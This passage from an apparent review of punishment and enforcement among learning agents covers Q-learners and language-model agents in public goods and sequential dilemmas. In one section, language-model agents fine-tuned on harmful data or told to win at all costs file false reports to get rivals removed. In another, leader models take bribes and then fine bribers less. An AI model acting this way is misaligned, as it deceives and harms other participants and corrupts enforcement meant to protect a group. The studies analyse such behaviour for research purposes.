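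Ordinary learners still failed to cooperate in either game. The shooter pays its fee immediately, whereas the benefit of a healthier orchard comes later and goes to everyone. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave some agents an additional motive, inequity aversion, which they adapted from a well-known economic model of fairness. Such an agent learns from

reward − (α/4) × (how far others are ahead of it) − (β/4) × (how far it is ahead of others)

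where each bracket is a sum over the four other agents and compares recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. The first term acts like envy and the second like guilt. With α = 5, the value that worked best, an agent that is 2 points behind one rival loses 2.5 points per step. Fining that rival wipes out the gap, which gives the envious agent a reason to pay the fee.

In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard from being depleted, because it fined the agents that overharvested and they learned to hold back. The method was very wasteful. Each fine destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the group lost a large part of its harvest this way. When the researchers delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting, effective policing did not develop.

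Envy did not help in Cleanup. Fines can penalize agents for staying among the apples, but they do not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better. In groups made up entirely of guilty agents, two of the five agents regularly cleaned, and the groups avoided the losses from fines.

An envious agent punishes others for being ahead rather than for defecting. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead tend to be those that take too much. But like other agents that judge by outcomes, an envious agent would also punish an agent that was merely lucky.

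Later experiments confirm that adding a fine to the list of actions is often not enough to produce cooperation. When Tang and colleagues added one for standard independent learners in four sequential dilemmas, the learners failed to cooperate. In their own method, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's moves would most reduce its own reward. A fixed rule then fines those moves in proportion to the predicted harm, so agents do not have to discover punishment themselves. The rule imposes fines less often if earlier ones have not reduced the harmful moves. Each fine reduces the punisher's reward by as much as the target's.

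The results depended heavily on the quality of this definition of defection. In Coins, where an agent loses 2 points when its partner picks up one of its coins, two agents with trained networks earned 24.6 points in total. Two agents with untrained networks, which in effect fined arbitrary moves by the same amount, got no benefit from the fines and earned 0.01.

### A penalty paid to the punisher

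Schmid and colleagues let agents punish without losing reward themselves. Their Q-learners meet in random pairs, and each chooses its own move and whether to penalise cooperation, defection or neither in its partner. If the partner makes the penalised move, it loses a fixed amount of reward to the punisher, so fines do not change the group's total reward.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 0.5 whatever the partner does, and a transfer of 2 points worked best. The next table compares this transfer with an ordinary fine, which takes 1 point from the punisher each time it is used, and shows how each policy changes the punisher's average reward per round.

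| Policy | 80 per cent of partners defect | 10 per cent of partners defect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine defection, paying 1 per hit | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Penalise defection, collecting 2 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Penalise cooperation, collecting 2 | +0.4 | +1.8 |

With the ordinary fine, a learner that looks only at its immediate reward should never punish. With the transfer, penalising defection earns the most reward while defection is common, so agents learn to do it even if they have no concern for others. This deters defection once the share of agents penalising defection exceeds the share penalising cooperation by more than 0.25, because at that difference the expected extra penalty for defecting (0.25 × 2) equals the gain of 0.5. But as defection becomes rare, penalising cooperation becomes far more rewarding, because the transfer rewards agents for correctly guessing their partner's move, whether or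 not that move deserves a penalty. Other models avoid this problem by rewarding only justified punishment.

Both effects appeared in the simulations. In the two-player game, the learners consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps, whereas some runs without penalties ended in mutual defection. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 learners, cooperation rose above 90 per cent. These games needed much larger transfers. With 64 learners, the transfers were as large as 160 points, although an agent saves less than 1 point by not contributing.

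At the end of those runs, about 50 of the 64 agents cooperated and penalised defection. Around ten cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. More than a fifth of the population therefore punished unjustly. At these proportions, penalising cooperation earns about 150 points per round and penalising defection about 10, so the 50 agents that penalised defection would have earned more by penalising cooperation instead.

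Schmid and colleagues found that the agents' incentives run in a circle with no stable end point. The agents probably settled on cooperation anyway because they gradually stopped exploring, which the researchers suggest as a possible explanation. At first the agents chose every move at random, but by the end they did so only once in 10,000 moves. If exploration continued, this cooperation might not last.

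The transfer can also distract agents from the game. Tang and colleagues tested it in their four sequential dilemmas, and in three it led to lower group rewards than ordinary independent learning. The agents pursued rewards from penalties and neglected tasks such as clearing snow or hunting.

### Punishment that only defectors can suffer

Unjust punishment is impossible in the model of Zhao and colleagues. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent learns only whether to cooperate or defect, given how many agents in its neighbourhood cooperated. Punishment is automatic, with each cooperator having a 20 per cent chance of fining all its defecting neighbours and paying a fee for each one.

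Without punishment, about 47 per cent of the agents cooperated. When the fee for punishing was low, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. Small fines led to less cooperation than no punishment when the fee was high. At a fee of 0.4, almost no agents cooperated if the fine was 0.62 or less, but cooperation returned to a high level when the fine was 0.63.

The payoffs of a single round help to explain this jump. Defecting gains 0.1 in each of the four games. If n neighbours cooperate, the fine is p and the fee is c, and payoffs add up over the four games, the total advantage of defecting is

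0.4 − 0.2 × p × n + 0.2 × c × (4 − n)

The second term is the expected fines, and the third is the expected fees a cooperator would pay. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the advantage of defecting is −0.08 for an agent surrounded by cooperators, so it does slightly better by cooperating. For an agent surrounded by defectors, punishment raises the advantage of defecting from 0.4 to 0.72. Punishment thus strengthens cooperation where it is already common but weakens it where it is rare.

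The outcome can therefore depend on chance. With a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.525, some runs ended with cooperators nearly everywhere and others with almost none, though the settings were identical. Cooperation survived if the cooperators formed compact clusters early enough to spread.

Restricting the agents to cooperators who punish and defectors who are punished excludes three problems. Punishers never punish a cooperator by mistake, so they need no way of telling who defected. Defectors never punish, although they do in the simulations of Schmid and colleagues. And a cooperator cannot leave punishment to others, because the only way to avoid the fee for punishing is to defect. This last restriction makes costly punishment look more harmful to cooperation than it might be if agents could cooperate without punishing.

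Agents that can choose whom to punish do not always choose defectors. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language-model agents played a public goods game with a punishment stage, and those that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, though not at every model size. Retaliation does not explain this, because the amount of punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the amount it gave in the next. The pattern could not have appeared in a game where agents could punish only defectors.

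### Reporting a violator to have it removed

In a July 2026 study, Ye and Steinhardt let language-model agents choose whom to punish but gave them written rules. The agents compete in one of three settings: writing social media posts that promote products, answering users' questions as rival chatbots, or fishing in a shared lake. The rules, adapted from real policies, forbid practices such as deceptive claims and unsustainable fishing. Each run lasts up to 15 rounds. The agents' models do not learn during a run, but each agent sees its own observations and actions from the last five rounds and can adjust its behaviour.

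In any round, an agent can report others, giving a reason. There is no penalty for reporting. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report permanently removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on. The remaining agents learn which agent was removed but not who reported it.

Half the agents in each run were "good" and half "bad". Some of the bad agents were fine-tuned on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others were instructed to win at all costs, in some versions with hints or orders to misuse the reports.

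The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. As in Gathering, an agent benefits from removing any competitor, whatever that competitor has done. In the fishing setting, where heavy harvesters directly reduce everyone's catch, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Agents instructed to win at all costs made so many false reports there that most of the fishers were removed within three rounds.

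Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simple mechanism with four others:

- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report and removes the accused only if it finds a violation.
- **Backfire:** the same check applies, but a rejected report removes the reporter.
- **RepVote:** each reporter has a reliability score, (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v and f count its valid and false reports. Reports add up by reliability, and the check takes place only when the total against an agent reaches 2/3.
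- **EscRepVote:** false reports count for more, and each counts for more than the last.

A new reporter has a reliability score of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. Under RepVote, two false reports lower the score to 0.4. Under EscRepVote, if the first false report counts as three and the second as six, the score falls to 2/12, or about 0.17, leaving the agent little influence.

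The next table shows how well each mechanism separated violators from rule-abiding agents when the bad agents were fine-tuned. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

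The simple mechanism did worse than random removal in five of the twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven. Backfire did very well against agents explicitly ordered to misuse reports, because their own false reports removed them. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake, which helps explain its poor result among the chatbots.

These scores measure whether the right agents were removed, not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better. They also depend on another language model's judgement of who broke the rules. A stronger model agreed with that judgement on 81 to 89 per cent of agents and tended to find more violations.

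## Who pays for punishing

A fine that deters defection benefits the whole group, but only the punisher gives up reward to impose it. An agent can therefore earn more by cooperating and leaving the punishment to others. This is called second-order free riding, because the agent contributes to the common pool but not to punishing defectors.

### The cheapest way to cooperate

In the same five-agent public goods game, each agent starts with ten points and r/n is 0.5. One agent keeps its ten points and the other four contribute all of theirs. Two of the four then spend 1 point each to take 3 points from the free rider.

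| Agent | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 30 | 24 |
| Each of the two punishers | 20 | 19 |
| Each of the two other cooperators | 20 | 20 |

The free rider would have earned 25 by contributing, so the fines make defection unprofitable. But the cooperators that did not punish end up 1 point ahead of those that did. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses the same three types in an evolutionary model. A punisher contributes to the pool and gives up γ to impose a larger fine β on each defector. Here γ is 1 and β is 3.

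If one of the two punishers stops, the free rider loses only 3 points and ends with 27, so defecting again gives it more points than cooperating. Every other agent then loses 5 points in each round that the defection continues. A far-sighted agent that takes this loss into account would keep punishing, but a learner that considers only its immediate reward would stop to save one point. With three punishers, even a far-sighted agent has reason to stop, because the other two are enough to deter defection.

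The problem remains even when deterrence succeeds. Once everyone contributes, punishers and other cooperators both earn 25, so agents gain nothing from being willing to punish. When an agent then defects by accident, the punishers lose a point and the other cooperators lose nothing. If agents gradually stop punishing for this reason, defection becomes profitable again.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

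Robert Axelrod's 1986 article *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* models 20 agents with two inherited traits. Boldness is how much risk of being seen an agent will accept when it defects, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. A punished defector loses 9, and the punisher loses 2. Agents with higher scores have more offspring. Because punishers lose points, vengefulness tended to decline, and boldness then increased.

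Axelrod next added what he called a metanorm, which allowed agents to punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. The punisher again lost 2 points and the target lost 9. An agent that ignored a defection now saved 2 points but risked losing 9. In all five of his runs, vengefulness became high and defection became rare.

The same problem recurs with the metanorm, because punishing a non-punisher also lowers the punisher's own payoff. An agent can punish defectors but leave the punishment of non-punishers to others, which makes it a third-order free rider. Punishing third-order free riders would create fourth-order ones, and so on. Axelrod's model avoids this regress by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so no agent can reliably punish defectors while ignoring non-punishers. When José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in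 2005, they could reverse Axelrod's findings by running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters.

Pool punishment can limit the regress because, as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, anyone who has not contributed to the fund is identifiable even if nobody defects. They also discuss two ways to make punishing worthwhile without a metanorm. Punishers can receive a direct reward, as in Schmid and colleagues' model, where the fine goes to the punisher, or they can gain a better reputation, which attracts better partners.

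### Five learners and two prices for punishing

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested both ideas on reinforcement learners. Each simulation has five agents that learn independently, each with up to three separate neural networks trained by Q-learning. One network chooses a partner, another chooses whether to cooperate, and the third chooses whether to punish. Each simulation lasts 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each one twenty times.

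At the start of an episode, each agent either chooses a partner or receives one at random, depending on the experiment. A chosen agent cannot refuse, so popular agents play more games. Each pair then plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first preprint of Dasgupta and Musolesi's study gives the payoffs as 4, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, agents can punish. Under direct punishment, each partner decides whether to punish the other. Under third-party punishment, two randomly selected outsiders each decide whether to punish one of the players. Some populations use both kinds of punishment.

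Every agent has a public reputation, a running total that starts no new count between episodes:

- Cooperating adds 1 and defecting subtracts 1.
- Punishing a defector adds 2.
- Punishing a cooperator subtracts 3.

Any punishment takes 3 points of reward from the target and 10 from the punisher. If the target defected, the punisher gets back 7 points in what may be called the costly version (a net loss of 3) and 12 in the profitable version (a net gain of 2). An agent that punishes a cooperator gets nothing back in either version. The next table gives the rewards for one round if both players punish every defection and never punish cooperation.

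| Moves | Before punishment | Costly version | Profitable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One defects | Defector 4, cooperator 0 | Defector 1, cooperator −3 | Defector 1, cooperator 2 |
| Both defect | 1 each | −5 each | 0 each |

If agents punished this reliably, cooperating would earn 2 points more than defecting in both versions, whatever the partner did. The versions differ only in the punisher's incentive. A cooperator that doesn't punish a defector ends the round with 0. If it punishes, it ends with −3 in the costly version and 2 in the profitable one.

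When punishing lowered the punisher's own reward, no population learned to cooperate, even with reputations and a choice of partner. Agents stopped punishing, and almost all of them defected. When punishing raised the punisher's reward, every population learned to cooperate. The researchers did not report any intermediate values, so the results do not show how large the gain must be for cooperation to develop.

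In the version where punishing is profitable, the punisher receives 12 points but the target loses only 3, so most of the punisher's gain comes from outside the game. Dasgupta and Musolesi interpret this gain as inner satisfaction from punishing justly or as a material reward, such as the right to take an offender's property. In the simulation, the modeller supplies the extra points and also decides which punishments are just.

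### Could the agents have learned to punish for reputation?

Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner selection are not enough to overcome second-order free riding among reinforcement learners. The agents' design suggests a narrower conclusion, because the network that controls whether an agent punishes probably could not learn that punishing improves the agent's later prospects.

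In Q-learning, an action's later benefits affect its value only through the state that follows it. The punishment network's state contains just two moves, those of the players in the game it is judging. It does not contain the agent's own reputation. Suppose an agent in the costly version faces a defector. The updates for its two options aim at

- punish: −3 + 0.9 × (value of the next state)
- do not punish: 0 + 0.9 × (value of the next state)

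Under direct punishment, the next state is the pair of moves in the next round. The partner's playing network receives only the previous moves, not whether the partner was punished, so the next state should be much the same whether or not the agent punishes. The terms for later rewards therefore cancel, leaving −3 for punishing and 0 for not punishing. Any extra games and reward from a good reputation would raise the estimated values of both choices equally.

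Third-party populations differ slightly because their playing networks also take reputations as input, so a partner could treat an agent better if it has a good reputation. But a third-party punisher next judges a game between other agents, so its next state would not reflect this better treatment.

The later benefit of punishing could have been large enough to matter. If one more agent chooses the punisher as its partner, the punisher plays ten extra rounds, which are worth 30 points if both cooperate. That would offset ten punishments in the version where punishers lose points for punishing.

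Even an agent able to pursue reputation would have lost less reward by cooperating than by punishing. Defecting lowers an agent's reputation by 1 and cooperating raises it by 1, so cooperating instead of defecting improves its reputation by 2 and reduces its reward by 1 point. Punishing a defector also adds 2 to its reputation but reduces its reward by 3 points. Because reputations accumulate over at least 20,000 rounds, 2 more points soon make little difference to how an agent compares with the others.

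It's also unclear how much the agents valued punishers as partners. In the profitable version, every population with partner selection learned to choose cooperators in nearly all cases, but none learned to prefer agents that punished over agents that did not. Dasgupta and Musolesi report a preference for just punishers under direct punishment. However, they measure this by the share of chosen partners that had mostly punished justly, which also rises when just punishment becomes more common.

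A fairer test of reputation would let the agent observe its own standing when deciding whether to punish, and learn from all the rewards that follow from that standing. The failure of the version in which punishing reduces the punisher's own reward does not show what such an agent would learn.

### Direct and third-party punishment when punishing pays

All the study's other findings about punishment come from the version in which punishing earned agents a net reward. This reward led to cooperation in every population, but populations differed in how they reached it and how much they lost along the way.

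| Who punishes | Early learning | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Much unjust punishment and defection | Lowest | Highest |
| Outsiders | Mostly just punishment, and a quick rise in cooperation | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Just punishment within 100 episodes, and the fastest rise | Highest | Lowest |

Under direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators so often that there was little reason to cooperate. Punishing a defector gains an agent 2 points and punishing a cooperator loses it 10, so an agent that punishes indiscriminately gains on average only if more than five in six of its targets defect. The agents therefore had to learn to tell defectors from cooperators, which they did rapidly after about 140 episodes. Defection was common by then, so they had many chances to learn that punishing it earned points. Cooperation rose steeply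 from about episode 350.

Punishment then became rarer because there were fewer defectors left to punish profitably. This weakened the pressure on the remaining defectors, and about a tenth of the population continued to defect. Without partner selection, cooperation also fluctuated slightly after episode 750, as free riding and punishment rose and fell in turn. Rewarding punishers therefore motivates agents to punish only while there are defectors.

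With third-party punishment, by contrast, agents punished mostly defectors from early on, and cooperation rose quickly. Some agents kept punishing cooperators to the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the quick rise in cooperation left too few defectors for all the agents to learn which punishments were worthwhile.

Unjust punishment explains why the most cooperative populations did not earn the most. Each unjust punishment removes 13 points, 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Two agents that move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gain only 4 points per round between them, so one unjust punishment cancels the gain from more than three rounds of cooperation. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances to make this mistake, and they ended with the lowest total reward.

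A just punishment reduces the total reward by only 1 point, because the punisher receives an external reward of 12 points that offsets most of the loss. Without this external reward, each just punishment would also reduce the total by 13 points. The ranking by total reward therefore depends partly on counting the external reward without deducting it elsewhere.

Random exploration may have caused some of the remaining unjust punishment. The punishment network kept choosing at random in at least one decision out of five, which alone would make it punish about one cooperator in ten. This is hard to reconcile with the report that direct punishers eventually punished only defectors, unless the measurements exclude random choices.

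### When reputation gets in the way

Agents can use reputation to decide whether to cooperate or punish, as well as to choose a partner. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested adding reputation to the inputs of the playing network, the punishment network, both or neither. The agents could choose their partners in every test.

| Networks that see reputations | Result with third-party punishment | Result with direct punishment |
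|---|---|---|
| Neither | Most cooperation at first, less later | Most cooperation |
| Playing only | Most cooperation in the long run | Some cooperation |
| Punishment only | Defection | Defection |
| Both | Defection | Least cooperation |

Giving the punishment network reputations as input was harmful in every case. Whether a punishment earns 12 points depends only on the target's latest move, which the network already receives, so reputation adds no useful information and gives the network more to learn. Reputation might be more useful if agents could not observe one another's moves so reliably.

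In the main experiments, the researchers gave each population the inputs that suited it best. Agents under third-party punishment therefore saw reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, while those under direct punishment did not. This extra information may partly explain the higher cooperation under third-party punishment, since third-party populations ended up cooperating less without it.

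A reputation score based on moves in the game worked almost as well as one that also counted punishments. A score based only on punishments produced the most cooperation for about 500 episodes, but then did much worse. Without either punishment or partner selection, all the agents ended up defecting, even though they could see reputations and previous moves. The general pattern was similar in populations of up to 30 agents.

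### A rule that stops punishing when punishment fails

Another approach is to make punishers lose some reward when they punish, but keep the loss small. Tang and colleagues designed Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (May 2026), which combines trained networks with rule-based fines, to do this. Their rule adapts punishment to whether past punishments have worked. An earlier scheme by Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, started from Axelrod's model and adapted punishment to reputation.

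The agent divides time into windows of equal length and records how often a given partner defects in each. It counts punishment in a window as a failure if defection is not negligible and either

- the partner defected at least as often as in the previous window, or
- the partner's rate of defection was almost the same as its average over all earlier windows.

The probability of punishing the partner's next defection is then

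p = 1 − (failed windows / past windows judged)

Every partner starts with p = 1. If punishment has failed in four of the ten windows judged so far, p is 0.6. The size of the fine also varies. In a public goods game with partial contributions, a full defector received the maximum fine, agents that contributed 0.1 received 79 per cent of it, those that contributed 0.2 received 70 per cent, and full contributors received no fine.

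Tang and colleagues analysed the rule in a game with five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3. Keeping the endowment gains 1 and forgoes a return of 0.6, so the net gain g is 0.4. The four other players each fine a defector δ, so contributing is better if 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, the agents needed somewhat larger fines. They cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or above at every punishment cost tested (up to 1.4), but at a fine of 0.2 only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

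The mathematical condition does not include the cost of punishing, because an agent incurs it whether or not it contributes. This also prevents second-order free riding. An agent learns how to play the game, but the fixed rule determines when it punishes, so it cannot choose to avoid the cost. Tang and colleagues show that such agents can sustain cooperation, but not that a learner would adopt the rule if it could leave punishment to others.

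The researchers compared the method with seven others in Coins and three further grid worlds. In one, agents clear snow that blocks everyone. In another, they can hunt a stag together or settle for a hare alone. In the third, some agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently reduces the value of ordinary ones. Agents using the adaptive rule had the best group results in all four worlds. The closest competitor, a method in which agents learn to mix their rewards, was slower to reach cooperation in Coins and the snow game, and did worse than ordinary independent learners in the berry game.

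Tests with parts of the method removed reveal where these gains came from. The figures are group rewards, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Coins | Snow | Stag hunt | Berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.6 | 18.96 | 439.3 |
| Always punishes defection | 24.62 | 119.5 | 18.96 | 438.8 |
| Untrained judgement of harm | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |

The adaptive probability made almost no difference when all the agents used the method. They soon stopped defecting, so it hardly mattered whether the rule would still have punished defection. The figures also exclude the fines and the cost of imposing them, which the adaptive probability should reduce. Nearly all the measured advantage came from judging correctly which moves did harm.

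When partners were programmed always to defect, the adaptive agent punished them heavily at first and less as its punishments failed, whereas a version that always punished kept giving up reward to no effect. When partners could learn, the adaptive agent punished less because they began to cooperate.

Giving up on a stubborn defector saves money but weakens deterrence. With the fine of 0.7 used in the public goods game above, a single punisher deters defection only if 0.7p > 0.4, so p must exceed about 0.57. A defector that holds out until punishment has failed in more than 43 per cent of windows can then defect profitably. With four punishers, p would only have to exceed about 0.14. Tang and colleagues did not test opponents trained to exploit the rule this way.

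### Will language models pay to punish?

Language-model agents can reason in advance about the benefits of enforcement, so they might avoid Q-learners' difficulty in linking a fine to its later effects. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with models available in early 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

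The researchers compared the results with the experiment on people that they had adapted. The next table gives six of the ten results.

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 50 |
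| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 60 |

The models mostly rewarded others, whereas people mostly punished. Either sanction uses one of the sender's tokens, so the models' preference for rewards does not just reflect reluctance to spend tokens. A reward only moves a token from one group member to another, but a punishment destroys four of the group's tokens. Llama's agents almost never punished, yet they contributed as much as people did. Models trained to reason at length tended to contribute less, and o1-mini's agents often kept nearly all their tokens on the grounds that contributing would reduce their own payoff.

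In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether agents would adopt rules for punishing one another. Six agents running on the model GPT-OSS-120B could propose rules every ten turns and pass them by majority vote. In 30 runs across three environments, they never proposed that an agent should spend its own resources to punish another. In 29 runs they adopted other penalties, such as automatic deductions from agents who contributed too little. These rules assumed that some authority would enforce them without using the members' resources, but the simulation had no such authority. Only ten runs used the public goods game, the one environment with a dedicated punishing action.

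Niranjani and colleagues also used an automated search to find rules for the same game. The best set was for agents to contribute all ten tokens each round, announce that they would, and spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less. Average wealth rose to 74 per cent of a benchmark based on full cooperation, compared with 56 per cent when the agents wrote their own rules and about 48 per cent with no rules.

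They attribute much of this advantage to punishment. But their appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishing, and reports zero conflict in every run. By that definition, no agent ever spent tokens on punishing. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute everything.

*Avalon-M1* (November 2026) also suggests that punishment can affect behaviour even when agents rarely use it. The paper describes a language model trained on rewards that depend on a group's performance. At different points in its training, a small version of the model contributed between 31 and 81 per cent of its endowment in a public goods game without punishment. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. The comparison measures the effect of making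 punishment possible, not whether agents would keep paying for it if they had to use it often.

Giving one agent the power to fine at no cost removes the temptation to leave the expense to others. Baltaji and Varshney studied this arrangement in 4,320 games of 15 rounds, using GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. One of the five players is the leader and has a budget for fines, which renews each round and which it cannot keep. In some games the other players can offer the leader money, and it can accept a payment and still fine the payer.

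Bribery can then replace second-order free riding as the obstacle to enforcement. Suppose a member would contribute its ten points to avoid a fine, but can bribe the leader not to impose one. With r/n at 0.3, the member gains 7 points by keeping its ten, while the leader and every other member lose 3 each because the pool is smaller. Any bribe between 3 and 7 points therefore leaves both the member and the leader better off. At 0.5 or above, no bribe can benefit both, because the leader loses at least as much as the member gains. But if the member would keep its points even if fined, the leader gains from any bribe.

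Luna leaders imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered bribes, even when told to put the group's earnings first. Haiku members rarely offered bribes, but Baltaji and Varshney found that Haiku leaders set fines so poorly that the fines eroded the gains from cooperation. Leaders lose nothing by imposing a fine, but each fine reduces the group's total earnings. With r/n at 0.3, a 10-point contribution raises that total by 5 points, so a 6-point fine removes more than the contribution adds.

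Making contributions, bribes and fines public had mixed effects. It reduced group earnings when one member always kept its points and offered the leader a minimal bribe, perhaps because the others could now see that free riding went unpunished.

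## Signals of punishment: threats, costly displays and messages

An agent that punishes defectors usually loses reward each time it does so. If the others knew in advance that it would punish, many of them would cooperate, and it would seldom have to. A punisher can therefore gain from sending a signal, an observable act or mark that can change what others believe about the sender's type or coming behaviour. It can use signals in three ways:

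- to threaten, by announcing that it will punish
- to advertise a punishment it has already given
- to tell others which conduct the punishment was for.

A fishing crew might warn that it will cut the nets of anyone who overfishes, hang up a net it has already cut, or post the catch limit that the net's owner broke. The warning is the easiest to fake, because a crew that would never cut a net can still give it.

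### When a false threat pays

A cheap signal costs the sender nothing, or next to nothing. A costly signal lowers the sender's own reward by some amount θ. Let b be what the sender gains when its partner cooperates instead of defecting, and h the amount by which the signal raises the probability that the partner cooperates. An agent with no intention of punishing gains by sending the signal if

hb > θ

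In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a partner's cooperation adds b = 3 points to the sender's payoff, whether the sender cooperates or defects. If the signal raises the partner's probability of cooperating from 0.2 to 0.8, then h = 0.6, and the sender gains from faking the signal as long as sending it deducts less than 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. Agents always gain from faking a free signal if it makes partners more likely to cooperate. Once every agent sends it, partners can't use it to tell who will punish, so they have no reason to keep responding.

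A real punisher gains more from the signal, because each defection it prevents also saves it the cost of punishing, k. It gains by signalling if h(b + k) > θ. With k = 1, only punishers gain by sending a signal that costs between 1.8 and 2.4 points, so a signal in that range is honest. It is also wasteful, because it costs the punisher at least as much as the punisher gains from its partner's cooperation. The punisher comes out ahead only because it has to punish less.

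The risk of exposure can deter faking, so the signal need not be costly. Suppose the partner defects despite the signal with probability d, and a sender that then fails to punish loses x. The sender gains from faking only if hb > θ + dx. In the example d is 0.2, so if exposure means losing 9 points or more, the sender gains nothing by faking even a free signal.

This protection is weak when partners rarely test the threat. If a learner that believes the threat defects only by chance, about once in twenty rounds, a faker can expect about 19 rounds of cooperation before the first test. Over those rounds, the faker would earn 57 points more than it would against a partner that always defects.

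### Advertising a punishment

Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, studied punishers that advertise what they have done. Theirs is an evolutionary model of one-shot games, and its full version has four strategies:

- Cooperators (C) always cooperate.
- Ordinary defectors (D) always defect.
- Signalling punishers (PT) cooperate, but they fine any agent that defects against them and pay to advertise the fine.
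- Fearful defectors (DT) cooperate with agents that have advertised a fine and defect against everyone else.

A punisher gives up k to take f from a defector, and gives up θ to advertise. In the main example, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1, k = 1, f = 3 and θ = 1. The next table gives the row strategy's payoff in a very large population. A punisher may fine a fearful defector once before advertising, but in a population this large that single fine makes no difference to the averages.

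| | Against PT | Against D | Against DT | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT | R = 1 | S − k − θ = −3 | R = 1 | R = 1 |
| D | T − f = −1 | P = 0 | P = 0 | T = 2 |
| DT | R = 1 | P = 0 | P = 0 | T = 2 |
| C | R = 1 | S = −1 | S = −1 | R = 1 |

Fearful and ordinary defectors earn different amounts only when they meet a signalling punisher. The fearful defector then cooperates and earns R, while the ordinary one defects and earns T − f. Fearful defectors therefore do better whenever f > T − R, which is the condition for deterrence when defection is always punished.

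Fearful defectors also allow punishers to spread when rare. A lone punisher in a population of defectors earns 1 from each fearful one and −3 from each ordinary one, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. The punisher does better than they do if the share of ordinary defectors is below

(R − P)/(R − S + k + θ)

which is a quarter here. With an almost free signal (θ = 0.01) the limit rises to about a third, and at θ = 4 it falls to a seventh. Without signalling, a lone punisher would earn −2 against every defector and could not spread. The size of the fine does not appear in the formula. A heavier fine helps punishers only indirectly, by making ordinary defectors do worse than fearful ones.

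Signalling can also remove the advantage of leaving punishment to others. Fearful defectors cooperate with punishers but exploit cooperators who do not punish. In the main example, punishers therefore earn more than these cooperators whenever fearful defectors outnumber ordinary defectors.

If all the defectors are ordinary, however, signalling puts punishers at a disadvantage. Punishers spread only when their share of the population exceeds the point at which they and the defectors earn the same. Cimpeanu and Han calculated that this point is one-half without signalling and three-fifths with it. They interpret the increase as a slight advantage for signalling punishers, but the payoffs imply the reverse. When punishers make up 55 per cent of the population, defectors average −0.55, punishers that do not signal average −0.35, and punishers that signal average −0.80.

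The researchers then simulated populations of 100 agents, each of which plays every other agent once per generation. Without signalling, punishment raised cooperation only if the fine was more than three times the cost of imposing it. With an almost free signal, punishers and cooperators together made up close to half the population even when the fine was smaller than that cost, and about 70 per cent when it was more than one and a half times the cost. These figures are shares of agents by strategy, and the share of cooperative moves can be higher. In a population split evenly between signalling punishers and fearful defectors, about three-quarters of all moves would be cooperative.

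Signalling also affected the agents' earnings. Universal cooperation would give each agent 99 points per generation, and universal defection 0. With relatively large fines, agents averaged around −25 points without signalling, because ordinary defectors kept defecting and being fined. With cheap signalling they averaged around 75, because once a punisher had advertised one fine, every fearful defector cooperated with that punisher.

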